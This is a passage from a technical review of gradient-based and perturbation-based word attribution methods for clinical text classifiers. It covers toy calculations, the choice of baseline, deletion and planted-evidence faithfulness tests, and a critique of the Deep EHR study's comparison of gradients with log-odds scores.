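The last two columns always match, because the scores in a phrase add up to the output weight times (u₁·e₁ + u₂·e₂). This is the output weight times the activation, which is the definition of the log-odds contribution. The scores also have signs again, and "regular" has gone from the largest score to the smallest. The scores of "left" and "ankle" add up to only 0.09, so "ankle" in the other patient's note would now get at most a faint colour, unless the two words have large scores of opposite signs that cancel.

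So a gradient can produce exactly the same scores as the log-odds calculation. The more important distinction is between sensitivity, how much the output would change if the input changed slightly, and contribution, how much the input added to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with two investments. The first returns 1.05 times the money put in and the second returns 10 times, so the next dollar would earn more in the second. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would have produced $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. The second investment ranks higher by sensitivity and the first by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

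A doctor who asks why the software gave this patient a 23% risk wants to know how much each word contributed to that figure. *Deep EHR* compared a contribution score, the log-odds, with a sensitivity score, the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in a word's embedding. Because the two scores measure different things, the comparison cannot show that gradients as such are noisy. In the paper's simplest convolutional model, multiplying each gradient by the word's embedding would have produced highlights close to the log-odds ones that Liu and colleagues preferred.

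Gradient times input matches a phrase's contribution exactly only if the filters have no bias. Suppose the arrhythmia filter has a bias of −0.5, so the two words must supply 2.5 to reach an activation of 2.0. Gradient times input then gives the phrase 0.9 × 2.5 = +2.25, while its contribution is still +1.8. The output layer's bias of −3.5 does not affect the score, because it is a constant and its derivative is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues noted that biases are often non-zero in practice. The convolutional networks in *Deep EHR* also use batch normalization, which shifts and rescales activations and so acts like a bias. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes a method that passes the biases back to the input and divides them among the words. This restores the total, but each word's score then includes an amount that does not depend on the word.

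Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, deletion by setting an input to zero, and two related methods all give equal scores, for single features and for groups of them, if and only if the model behaves linearly. One of their networks, a very shallow classifier of film reviews, was so close to linear that the choice of method made no difference.

Transformers are far from linear, and the scores also depend on where in the model the software takes the gradient. Many transformers begin with layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Doubling the vector before this step doesn't change the output, so the gradient there has no component in the vector's direction. Gradient times input, the dot product of the two, is then zero for every token, and no words would be highlighted. The same formula gives usable scores when applied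 just after the rescaling.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradient times input still depends on the gradient at a single point, the note as the doctor wrote it. This fails when the network has stopped responding. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a minimal example:

f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are also 0, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. In a clinical network, a hidden unit that responds to any sign of heart disease could level off in this way once the notes contain many such signs. The best-supported finding would then get no colour. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out that multiplying by the input uses the input's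 sign and strength but does not solve saturation.

Li, Chen and colleagues found that gradients failed to explain a simple recurrent network's prediction for the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, but its gradients were large for the clause about the plot and close to zero for "I hate the movie". Given only the clause about the plot, the network confidently predicted a positive review, so the negative prediction must have come from the words with near-zero scores. The researchers concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly non-linear networks.

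Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. The path starts from a baseline, an input that is meant to contain no information, and ends at the real note:

integrated gradients = (e − e′) · ∫₀¹ g(α) dα

e′ is the word's baseline embedding, and g(α) is the word's gradient when every embedding in the note has moved a fraction α of the way from its baseline to its real value. In the example with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. Its average, 0.5, times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

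The scores always add up to f(note) − f(baseline), a property called completeness. In the toy classifier, with the zero vector as the baseline for every word, the scores equal the three contributions and add up to −1.2 − (−3.5) = 2.3. This holds even when the arrhythmia filter has a bias of −0.5. The filter outputs zero for the first fifth of the path, so the phrase gets 0.8 × 2.25 = +1.8.

The differences between the methods show up when findings interact. The table takes the three ways of combining two phrases from the previous section, with a = b = 1, and scores each phrase's activation:

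| How the network combines the phrases | Joint effect | Gradient times input of each | Integrated gradients of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them: a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs both: relu(a + b − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Needs only one: 1 − relu(1 − a − b) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In these cases, gradient times input equals the deletion score and integrated gradients equal the Shapley value, but this isn't true in general. When the toy note mentions the arrhythmia twice, with activations of 2.0 and 1.6, the stronger mention has the larger activation at every point on the path from zero, so integrated gradients give it +1.80 and the weaker mention nothing. Shapley values would split the credit into 1.08 and 0.72. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same disagreement for the function min(x₁, x₂) and considered the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. The Shapley split is more useful for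 a doctor who wants to find every note that documents the arrhythmia.

Integrated gradients can also divide a probability among the words, which the log-odds contributions could do only if an order was chosen. Along the path from the zero baseline, the toy patient's probability rises from 0.029 to 0.231. Integrated gradients assign 15.8 percentage points to "atrial fibrillation", 10.5 to "furosemide" and −6.2 to "regular exercise". The figure for "atrial fibrillation" is between the 12 and 18 points that the term added when it came first or last. As with gradients of the probability, a strong finding will look weaker in a patient whose risk is already near 100%.

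In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) applied integrated gradients to a probability in this way. Their models, built on the transformer BERT, estimate the probability of dementia from speech transcripts. A positive score means that a token pushed the estimate toward dementia, and the same word can get different scores at different places in a transcript. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn against reading the scores as probabilities or clinical effect sizes.

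### Choosing a baseline for text

Every contribution is measured relative to a baseline, which integrated gradients require the developer to specify. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) classes gradient times input as a method with an implicit baseline, and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that this baseline is zero. The method therefore estimates the effect of setting the embedding to zero by extending a straight line from the real input.

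Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero vector for text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero should represent a word of no importance. They tested it on a convolutional network that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for and had the same general design as the one in *Deep EHR*. The scores identified "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer and showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. They acknowledged that a text of zero vectors is not a valid input.

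The position of zero in an embedding space is also somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a developer subtracts the same vector from every embedding, so that "atrial" and "fibrillation" each supply 0.3 less to the filter, then adds a filter bias of 0.6 to compensate and adjusts the other filters likewise. The network's prediction for every possible note stays the same, and so do the gradient norms. But gradient times input for "atrial fibrillation" falls from 1.8 to 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, and so do integrated gradients from zero.

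A baseline made of real tokens avoids this, because the token's embedding shifts along with all the others. Padding is the obvious choice, and Liu and colleagues used it as the reference for their isolated-phrase scores. Their simpler networks received 3,000 tokens per record, while the average record had about 1,300 words, so the networks were trained on long runs of padding. In transformers, the attention layers are usually set to ignore padding. Its embedding is then unlikely to represent "no information", and a baseline built from it is not much better than an arbitrary vector.

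Models such as BERT have a mask token, which stands for a hidden word during their initial training. It means roughly "a word that we don't know", which is close to what a doctor would mean by the absence of a finding. However, that training hides only a small share of the words at a time, so a note of all mask tokens is as unlike the training data as a note of all padding. Convolutional networks like those in *Deep EHR* generally have no mask token.

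In *Deep EHR*, Liu and colleagues used software to find negated phrases, such as "no chest pain", and gave each negated word the negative of its usual embedding. The zero vector is halfway between a finding recorded as present and the same finding denied, so for that model it is a reasonable way to represent a note that does not mention the finding.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with a set of axioms that they believed only their method satisfied within its class. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They supply four new sets of axioms that do single out the method. Both the original and the new axioms concern how to divide the difference from a given baseline among the words, so they don't determine which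 baseline to use. A developer can at least calculate the scores from two baselines and check whether the same words still score highest.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad deals with noise directly. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that the gradients of an image classifier can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They suggested averaging the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input:

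SmoothGrad = (1/n) × Σ g(x + noise)

where x is the whole input, n is the number of copies and the noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They found that σ worked well at 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye. They also pointed out that the scattered pixels in an unsmoothed map might be a faithful description of what the network does, in which case smoothing makes the picture tidier and less accurate.

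When the toy note mentions each finding once, a little noise doesn't change the gradient as long as the pooling selects the same phrases. When the note mentions the arrhythmia twice, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each dimension makes the pooling select the weaker mention in about a fifth of the copies, provided no other phrase is selected instead. The weaker mention then receives about a fifth of the gradient, so SmoothGrad colours it, while plain gradients leave it blank. SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, and "regular exercise" still ranks above "atrial fibrillation" unless the software also multiplies the gradient by the input.

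*AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that some of the noisy copies SmoothGrad makes of an image fall outside the range of valid inputs, which adds noise that averaging does not remove. In text, practically every copy is invalid, because an embedding plus random noise is not the embedding of any word.

### Computing cost

For a record of 1,300 words, the gradient norm and gradient times input each take one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad takes about 50 of each. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought integrated gradients within 5% of the correct total, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a way to check whether there are enough steps. If the scores don't add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the record and the baseline, the path needs more. Deleting every word in turn takes 1,300 forward passes, one per word,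 whereas the number of steps for integrated gradients doesn't depend on the record's length.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, found a way to compute integrated gradients with a single gradient calculation. If a network has no biases and uses only functions such as relu and max pooling, doubling the input doubles the output. The gradient is then the same all along the path from zero, so gradient times input equals integrated gradients exactly. Removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two applications they tried. The time saved might matter to a hospital that scores every inpatient each night, though a doctor opening one patient's record would hardly notice it.

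## Testing whether the highlighted words drive the prediction

A developer can calculate half a dozen scores for the same note, and they may contradict each other. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four sets of scores for one film-review sentence, all from the same BERT classifier. The gradient norm ranks the name "eastwood" highest. Gradient times input ranks it lowest, and so does LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. Integrated gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on names can't tell from these scores whether it does. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, human judgement can't settle which score is faithful, so the developer has to run tests on the model.

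### Deleting the highlighted words

The cheapest test removes the highlighted words and runs the model again. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability:

comprehensiveness = p(note) − p(note without the highlighted words)

Sufficiency is the fall when the model gets only the highlighted words:

sufficiency = p(note) − p(highlighted words only)

Faithful highlights should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency (despite the name, a low value means that the words are sufficient). In the toy classifier, removing "atrial fibrillation" lowers the probability from 0.23 to 0.05, so its comprehensiveness is 0.18. Keeping only that phrase gives a probability of 0.15, so its sufficiency is 0.08. The gradient norm would highlight "regular exercise" first. Removing that phrase raises the probability to 0.38, so its comprehensiveness is −0.15. Keeping only that phrase gives a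 probability of 0.01, so its sufficiency is 0.22.

Both measures depend on how much text the software highlights. If it highlights the whole note, sufficiency is a perfect zero. Testers therefore often delete the words step by step, starting with the highest score, and plot the probability after each step. The area over the deletion curve is the average fall from the original probability:

| Phrases deleted | Probability, deleting by contribution | Probability, deleting by gradient norm |
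|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| First | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| First two | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Average fall | 0.20 | 0.04 |

These measures, like gradients of the probability, shrink when a patient's predicted risk is near 0% or 100%, so an average over many patients mostly reflects those with mid-range risk.

Some papers report a deletion metric called "log-odds", which is usually the change in the logarithm of the predicted probability after masking the top-scoring words. The scores in a "log-odds" column may therefore evaluate highlights from any method, including gradients. For "atrial fibrillation" in the toy note, this metric is −1.59, while the log-odds as defined here change by −1.8.

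Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde tested the integrated gradients of their dementia models by deletion, masking the tokens that scored highest toward dementia, and by insertion, restoring those tokens to a masked transcript. With 5% of tokens, masking lowered a standard BERT classifier's probability of dementia by 0.026, and restoring raised it by 0.037. A second version of the model, which predicts by filling in a blank in the sentence "Patient has diagnosis …", was slightly more accurate (83% against 81%). But masking lowered its probability by only 0.008, and restoring lowered it by 0.019 when it should have raised it. With half the tokens, restoring lowered the probability by 0.09 in the fill-in version and raised it by 0.12 in the standard one. The masking effects are small, about the size of their variation between training runs, but the insertion results are clear enough to show that a more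 accurate model can have less faithful highlights.

The way tokens are ranked has to match what the test measures. When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ranked tokens by the absolute value of their scores and masked the top half, the standard classifier's probability of dementia rose by 0.33. Many of the largest scores belonged to tokens that counted against dementia, so faithful scores would produce a rise.

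### What deletion does to the text

A note with a fifth of its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so if the probability falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the broken text. Poerner, Roth and Schütze raised this objection to deletion tests in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (2018), and Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde treated their results at 50% masking as a stress test for the same reason. A stable prediction is also hard to interpret. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which models stayed confident after losing most of their input, even when the few remaining words looked like nonsense.

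*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions, such as masking tokens. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a set tolerance, and the interventions must be valid. For masking, validity means that the model saw masked text during training. The initial training of BERT-style models meets this condition only for light masking. A hospital that plans to rely on deletion tests could mask random words while training its classifier.

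Deletion tests also favour scores that come from deletion. A word's comprehensiveness is its deletion score measured in probability instead of log-odds, so when the software highlights a single word, no other method can beat the deletion score on comprehensiveness.

The isolated-phrase score has the same advantage in a sufficiency test. Measured in log-odds, the sufficiency of one phrase is:

f(note) − f(phrase alone) = [f(note) − f(empty input)] − isolated-phrase score

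The part in brackets is the same for every phrase. It is 2.3 for the toy note, so "atrial fibrillation" has a sufficiency of 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5. For any network, the phrase with the highest isolated-phrase score has the lowest sufficiency. If Liu and colleagues had compared single phrases this way, their log-odds method could not have done worse than gradients. The advantage is less certain with several highlighted words, because scores for single words don't account for redundancy between words or the effects of combining them.

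### Planting the evidence

The alternative is to build texts in which the tester knows where the evidence is. Poerner and colleagues made hybrid documents by splitting test documents into sentences, shuffling them and joining ten at a time. If a classifier labels the result "electronics", the highest-scoring word should come from a sentence that was originally in an electronics post. They used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, with two classes, and newsgroup posts on 20 topics. The table gives the share of hybrid documents in which each method's top word came from a sentence of the right class:

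| Method | Yelp, convolutional | Newsgroups, convolutional | Newsgroups, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Gradient norm | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Deletion, one word at a time | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Deletion, seven words at a time | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| LIMSSE (a variant of LIME) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

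The Yelp column is the closest to *Deep EHR* because it uses two classes and a convolutional network with max pooling. There the gradient norm did barely better than picking a word at random. Poerner and colleagues attribute its poor results to its lack of a sign. With only two classes, a word that is evidence against "positive" is evidence for "negative", and the norm is as likely to pick it as a word that supports the prediction. This is the best experimental support for the complaint that Liu and colleagues made about gradients in 2018, but it applies only to the norm, since gradient times input, computed from the same gradients, reached 0.86.

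Single-word deletion did worse than chance on Yelp. The Yelp networks have one output per class, and Poerner and colleagues measured how deleting a word changed the predicted class's output. This misses words that support the prediction by lowering the other class's output. Taking gradients of the probability, which depends on both outputs, raised the score for gradient times input from 0.86 to 0.95. The log-odds would also include both effects, because they are the difference between the two outputs.

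LIMSSE is the method most similar to the isolated-phrase score in this comparison. It runs the classifier on 3,000 random fragments of one to six words and fits a weight for each word to the results. It scored highest in most of the hybrid-document tests. Poerner and colleagues then tested it on a harder task. A network read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural, so the subject should have scored highest, even if it was far from the verb. When an LSTM predicted correctly, integrated gradients found the subject 78% of the time and LIMSSE 67%. Always choosing the word just before the verb would have found it 66% of the time. A method that only looks at short fragments can't detect when one word changes the meaning of another word outside the fragment. In a hospital note, the heading "Family history" may change the meaning of a diagnosis ten words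 later.

Even a perfect method would not score 1.0 on hybrid documents, because a positive review may contain negative sentences. The test also scores only the top word, so it can't show whether a display is noisy. A method can score highly and still highlight words throughout the rest of the page.

Bastings and colleagues planted the evidence before training, which gives a more certain answer. They invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original texts, inserted them into copies of real texts and let the tokens decide the label. Adding these copies made each training set 20% larger. They used three kinds of planted rule, or shortcut:

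- One token decides the label.
- A token decides the label only if a second token is also present.
- Two tokens decide the label by their order.

Bastings and colleagues then checked that the model had learned the rule. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, accuracy was at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance, so the planted tokens must have driven the predictions. They graded each method by precision at k, the share of the k top-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. They also measured how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the shortcut tokens.

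They applied this to BERT and an LSTM on film reviews and on Wikipedia comments that might be abusive. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Choices that papers often leave out, such as the baseline or whether to differentiate the log-odds or the probability, could significantly change a method's performance.

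A hospital could copy this procedure by adding an invented clinic code to copies of past notes and linking it to the outcome. If the highlighter misses the code, developers should not expect it to reveal a real shortcut, such as a template phrase from one ward. Finding the code would show that the highlighter can find a short, fixed string, but not that it can find evidence spread over the whole note, such as the verbose writing style in the *CausaLM* example.

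### Comparing with an untrained network

Highlights can look sensible for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. One check is to calculate the same scores for a network with random weights. If the two sets of highlights look alike, they come from the text or the architecture, not from training.

Atanasova and colleagues trained convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT on three datasets in which people had marked the important words. For both trained and untrained networks, they measured how well each method's scores matched those marks, with 1 being a perfect match. For BERT on pairs of sentences, the gradient norm scored 0.62 after training and 0.26 before it, while random scores got 0.30. For the LSTM on film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens, the gradient norm scored 0.108 after training and 0.106 before it, while random scores got 0.079. The LSTM's highlights therefore matched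 the human marks better than chance, but training barely improved the match. One possible reason is that reviewers often put their verdict at the beginning or end, where even an untrained LSTM that reads in both directions may respond most strongly.

This LSTM was also a poor classifier, so it had learned little that the highlights could reflect. Passing the check is weak evidence that the highlighted words drive the prediction, because it shows only that the scores depend on the trained weights.

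### Nearby notes and retrained models

If replacing "short of breath" with "breathless" hardly changes the prediction, the highlights on the rest of the note should hardly change either. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, using notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Their models predicted death in hospital from information available at admission. The most accurate was BigBird, a transformer for long texts, with an area under the curve (c-statistic) of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for logistic regression.

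One test replaced about a tenth of the words in each note with words that had similar embeddings, then recalculated the scores. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio found between the change in the scores and the change in the input, so lower values mean more stable scores. Another test added random noise to the input and used the scores to predict how the output would change. Infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions, so lower is again better.

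| Model and method | Local Lipschitz | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| BigBird, gradient saliency | 32.8 | 0.064 |
| BigBird, integrated gradients | 21.5 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression, true contributions | 1.84 | 0.00192 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 1.08 | 0.00195 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.41 | 0.00184 |

For BigBird, integrated gradients did better than plain gradients on both measures. Naylor and colleagues also concluded that logistic regression's explanations were substantially better than BigBird's. That comparison is less secure because BigBird takes embeddings as input and the regression takes word frequencies, so the distances and the noise are not in the same units.

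The last three rows cast doubt on the measures themselves. The word contributions in a logistic regression are known exactly, so they should get the best possible scores. However, SHAP scored better on both measures, and LIME scored better on stability. In the one patient Naylor and colleagues show in detail, LIME's top words shared only "intubated" and "unrespons" with the true top words, yet over the whole sample its infidelity was almost the same as that of the true contributions. They call the infidelity result counterintuitive and recommend finding better ways to apply the measure to text. Stability has a simpler weakness, since a useless method that gave every note the same scores would be perfectly stable.

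When a hospital retrains its model, the highlighted words may also change even if a patient's predicted risk stays the same. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained their fill-in model five times, changing only the random seed. The transcripts describe the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing of a kitchen scene. On average, "cookies" shifted the prediction toward dementia by 0.11, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 0.19, so the word probably shifted it the other way in at least one run. "Okay" had the strongest average effect against dementia, at −0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

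Two training runs can produce models that rely on different words, and faithful highlights would then differ too, so such differences don't prove that the method is unstable. Atanasova and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by checking whether models with similar internal activations also received similar scores. No single method performed best.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also compared integrated gradients with SHAP. Of the 20 tokens with the strongest average scores in either direction, 11 had the same sign under both methods, when about ten would be expected by chance. The methods disagreed, for example, on whether "cookies" counted toward or against dementia. The SHAP scores came from a single training run, so part of the disagreement may come from variation between training runs rather than from the methods.

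Even if the methods had agreed, they could still have been wrong about which words drive the prediction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) scored internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a film-review task, then switched features off or amplified them to measure their actual effects. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed well with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 across the methods tested, but poorly with the measured effects. The study tested internal features rather than words, but methods that share the same assumptions could make the same mistakes on words.

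### Why the rankings differ

Atanasova and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Poerner and colleagues about the gradient norm. They masked words in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how well the model still classified the test set. The table gives the area under the resulting performance curve, where lower is better. Masking words in random order scored 56 on sentence pairs and 49 on film reviews.

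| Method | Convolutional, sentence pairs | Convolutional, film reviews | BERT, sentence pairs | BERT, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 34 | 49 | 38 | 49 |
| Gradient times input, averaged | 47 | 62 | 57 | 64 |
| Gradient times input, norm | 32 | 49 | 37 | 50 |
| Deletion | 54 | 60 | 55 | 69 |
| LIME | 56 | 59 | 48 | 59 |

The second and third rows both start by multiplying a word's gradient and embedding values in each dimension. Averaging these products gives gradient times input, as defined earlier, divided by the number of dimensions. Taking the norm squares the products before adding them, so they can't cancel out. Suppose one word has the products +0.9, −0.8 and +0.1, and another has +0.3, +0.3 and +0.3. The sums are 0.2 and 0.9, but the norms are 1.21 and 0.52, so the ranking of the two words reverses.

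Atanasova and colleagues suggested that averaging over so many dimensions smooths out the differences. But dividing every score by the same number can't change a ranking, so the more likely cause is that positive and negative products cancel. In a nearly linear network, this cancelling is correct because the network adds up evidence the same way. In BERT, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to larger changes, so the sum of hundreds of positive and negative products may be mostly error. In that case, the norm is a cruder but steadier measure of whether a word matters at all.

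This doesn't explain everything, since averaged gradient times input also did badly for the convolutional network, where Poerner and colleagues had found it competitive. The tasks and tests differ too. Deciding whether one sentence contradicts another depends on comparing words, so it is less meaningful to say that a single word counts for or against a prediction than it is in a restaurant review. A method's score on the masking test also depends on how well it ranks all the words, while the hybrid-document test only checks the word it ranks first.

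On film reviews, the only long texts in the study, the gradient norm did no better than a random order for either network, and deletion did worse. Repetition within reviews could explain much of deletion's poor result, since removing one of several similar remarks barely changes the prediction. The test set had only 199 reviews, and most of these scores varied by five to ten points between training runs, so small differences in the film-review columns mean little.

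Architecture also matters because it affects how accurate the gradients are, so a ranking of methods from one architecture is a poor basis for choosing a method for another. Poerner and colleagues explain that relu is linear for positive inputs, which makes gradients in their convolutional network exact instead of approximate. LSTMs contain functions that level off, which integrated gradients should handle better than gradient times input. On newsgroup posts, however, integrated gradients scored 0.60 for the LSTM and gradient times input scored 0.59. Poerner and colleagues suspected that 50 steps along the path were too few.

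### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved to large language models, where the results conflict just as much. *XAI-Units* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to respond to a planted trigger and measured how much of each method's attribution fell on the trigger. In the version built to respond deterministically, deletion scored 1.00, LIME 0.37, a form of SHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. In the other version, no method scored above 0.08. The deterministic case suits deletion very well because removing the only trigger removes the whole response, but clinical notes seldom have just one trigger.

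*DMDIntel* (2026) masked the top-scoring tokens in several language models and measured the drop in accuracy. On a hate-speech dataset, integrated gradients caused large drops by singling out a few explicit words, but missed tokens whose importance depended on context. A method can therefore score high on comprehensiveness even when its highlighting is very incomplete. A hospital display with this flaw would highlight "CHF" (congestive heart failure) but not the words describing worsening breathlessness.

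Many of these tests come from researchers promoting their own new method. *DMDIntel* reports that its method ranked first or second throughout. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports 40 wins out of 40 in one set of tests on text that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models generated. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compared its scores with gradient times input, LIME and deletion on six models but only seven prompts. None of these tests replaces a test on the hospital's own classifier.

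The most relevant recent benchmark for hospitals is by Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They trained three kinds of network for each of three tasks, predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) from MIMIC-IV, a newer collection of hospital records. They graded each interpretation method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which for "atrial fibrillation" in the toy note would be 0.18 × 0.92 ≈ 0.17.

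Integrated gradients beat LIME and random highlights in all nine combinations and SHAP in seven. LIME did worse than random highlights in three. It used only 200 altered copies per patient, which may have been too few for records with many entries. On the six combinations whose networks use attention, a method that weights the attention maps by their gradients beat integrated gradients four times and ran about 15 times faster. Jain and colleagues had found attention weights unreliable when displayed raw, without this gradient weighting. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP.

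The models in this benchmark used diagnosis codes and laboratory results, not text. Fan and colleagues warn that the ranking may not carry over to clinical notes.

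## What goes wrong on long clinical notes

Most of the tests described so far used film reviews, sentence pairs or structured records. A year of a patient's notes is much longer and more repetitive, and the 2018 judgement against gradients was based on text of that kind.

### The Deep EHR study

Liu and colleagues started with over 15 million notes from the 2014 to 2017 records of more than a million patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They kept patients with at least two visits in the twelve months of notes and at least two in the six-month prediction window, which left about 300,000. The networks predicted first diagnoses of heart failure, kidney failure and stroke, and for each disease the study left out patients who already had it.

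The researchers removed stop words such as "and", dropped words found in more than 80% of documents, and kept the 20,000 most common of the rest. After that, the average record had about 1,300 words, and one in ten had more than about 3,000. They padded the input to that length for every network except the visit-based one.

The table gives the area under the curve for each disease:

| Model | Heart failure | Kidney failure | Stroke |
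|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on laboratory values and demographics | 0.781 | 0.724 | 0.700 |
| Logistic regression on notes | 0.810 | 0.752 | 0.708 |
| Convolutional network on notes | 0.854 | 0.802 | 0.714 |
| Convolutional, with negation tags, hidden layer, laboratory values and demographics | 0.893 | 0.822 | 0.749 |
| Two-way LSTM with the same additions | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.753 |
| Visit-based network with laboratory values and demographics | 0.885 | 0.812 | 0.740 |

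The notes clearly helped, but the diseases are rare. Only 0.6% of the test records led to a diagnosis of heart failure. With the alarm threshold set to catch 15% of those cases, 14.5% of alarms were correct, so a doctor who read the highlights behind each alarm would be reading about a false alarm roughly six times out of seven. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the model needed higher precision before a clinic could act on it.

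The predicted probabilities may also be too high. Each training batch had a balanced number of positive and negative cases, although negative records outnumbered positive ones by 158 to 1 for heart failure. If the batches were evenly split for that disease, the log-odds are about ln(158) = 5.1 too high, and a displayed risk of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 0.6%. The shift is the same for every patient, so it affects only the bias and doesn't change the phrases' log-odds contributions.

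Negation tags lowered the predicted probability from 0.86 to 0.33 for one patient who did not have a stroke. The tagging software still made mistakes in that note, such as missing "black or bloody stools" at the end of a list of symptoms the patient did not have, so the network received those words as a present symptom. Highlighting them could accurately show what influenced the prediction and still mislead the doctor.

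Liu and colleagues also averaged the convolutional model's log-odds scores over all test patients who developed each disease, which led them to the word "daughter". Averaging over many records removes most random error, so the list of strong features has better support than the highlights on any single page.

### What the judgement rests on

The evidence against gradients is one figure with three highlighted examples. One uses the gradient norm, and the other two use log-odds scores, one from the convolutional network and one from the visit-based network. Liu and colleagues do not name the network behind the gradient example, so it may differ from the other examples in network as well as in score. They report no measure of noise and no ratings from clinicians.

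The comparison also pits log-odds scores, which are signed contributions, against the gradient norm, an unsigned sensitivity that cannot supply the two colours in the figure's key. A fair comparison would use gradient times input, which is signed, on the same network and the same record.

Even the two log-odds examples, which both highlight "coronary" and "fibrillation", differ on "jaundice" and "nocturia" (waking at night to urinate). They come from different networks, so each could be faithful to its own network. But a reader who finds both intuitive can't tell whether either is wrong.

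Gradients already had a reputation for noise, mostly from work on images. *QUACKIE* (2020), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, describes gradient maps as noisy, citing Smilkov and colleagues' work on image classifiers. The judgement that the gradient map in *Deep EHR* looked noisy is plausible, because a gradient norm on a long record has several faults that would be hard to notice in a short sentence.

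### Small scores on a thousand words

Suppose that 10 words in a 1,300-word record each score 0.2 and the other 1,290 each score 0.01. The weak words add up to 12.9 and the strong ones to 2.0, so the weak words make up 87% of the total. This may do little harm when the words are highlighted, since a word at 0.01 would look almost white beside one at 0.2. But if software adds up the scores in each note to show which visit was important, the longest note will usually rank first. If scores could be positive or negative and the weak ones had random signs, most of the weak scores would cancel, and their sum would typically be about 0.36 above or below zero.

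Random error also produces larger extremes in longer texts. Suppose the scores of irrelevant words vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one real finding scores 0.25. In a sentence of 20 words, the chance that any irrelevant word scores higher is about 12%. In a record of 1,300 words, about eight will, or about sixteen if the display ignores signs, so the finding is no longer near the top of the list even though its score is the same.

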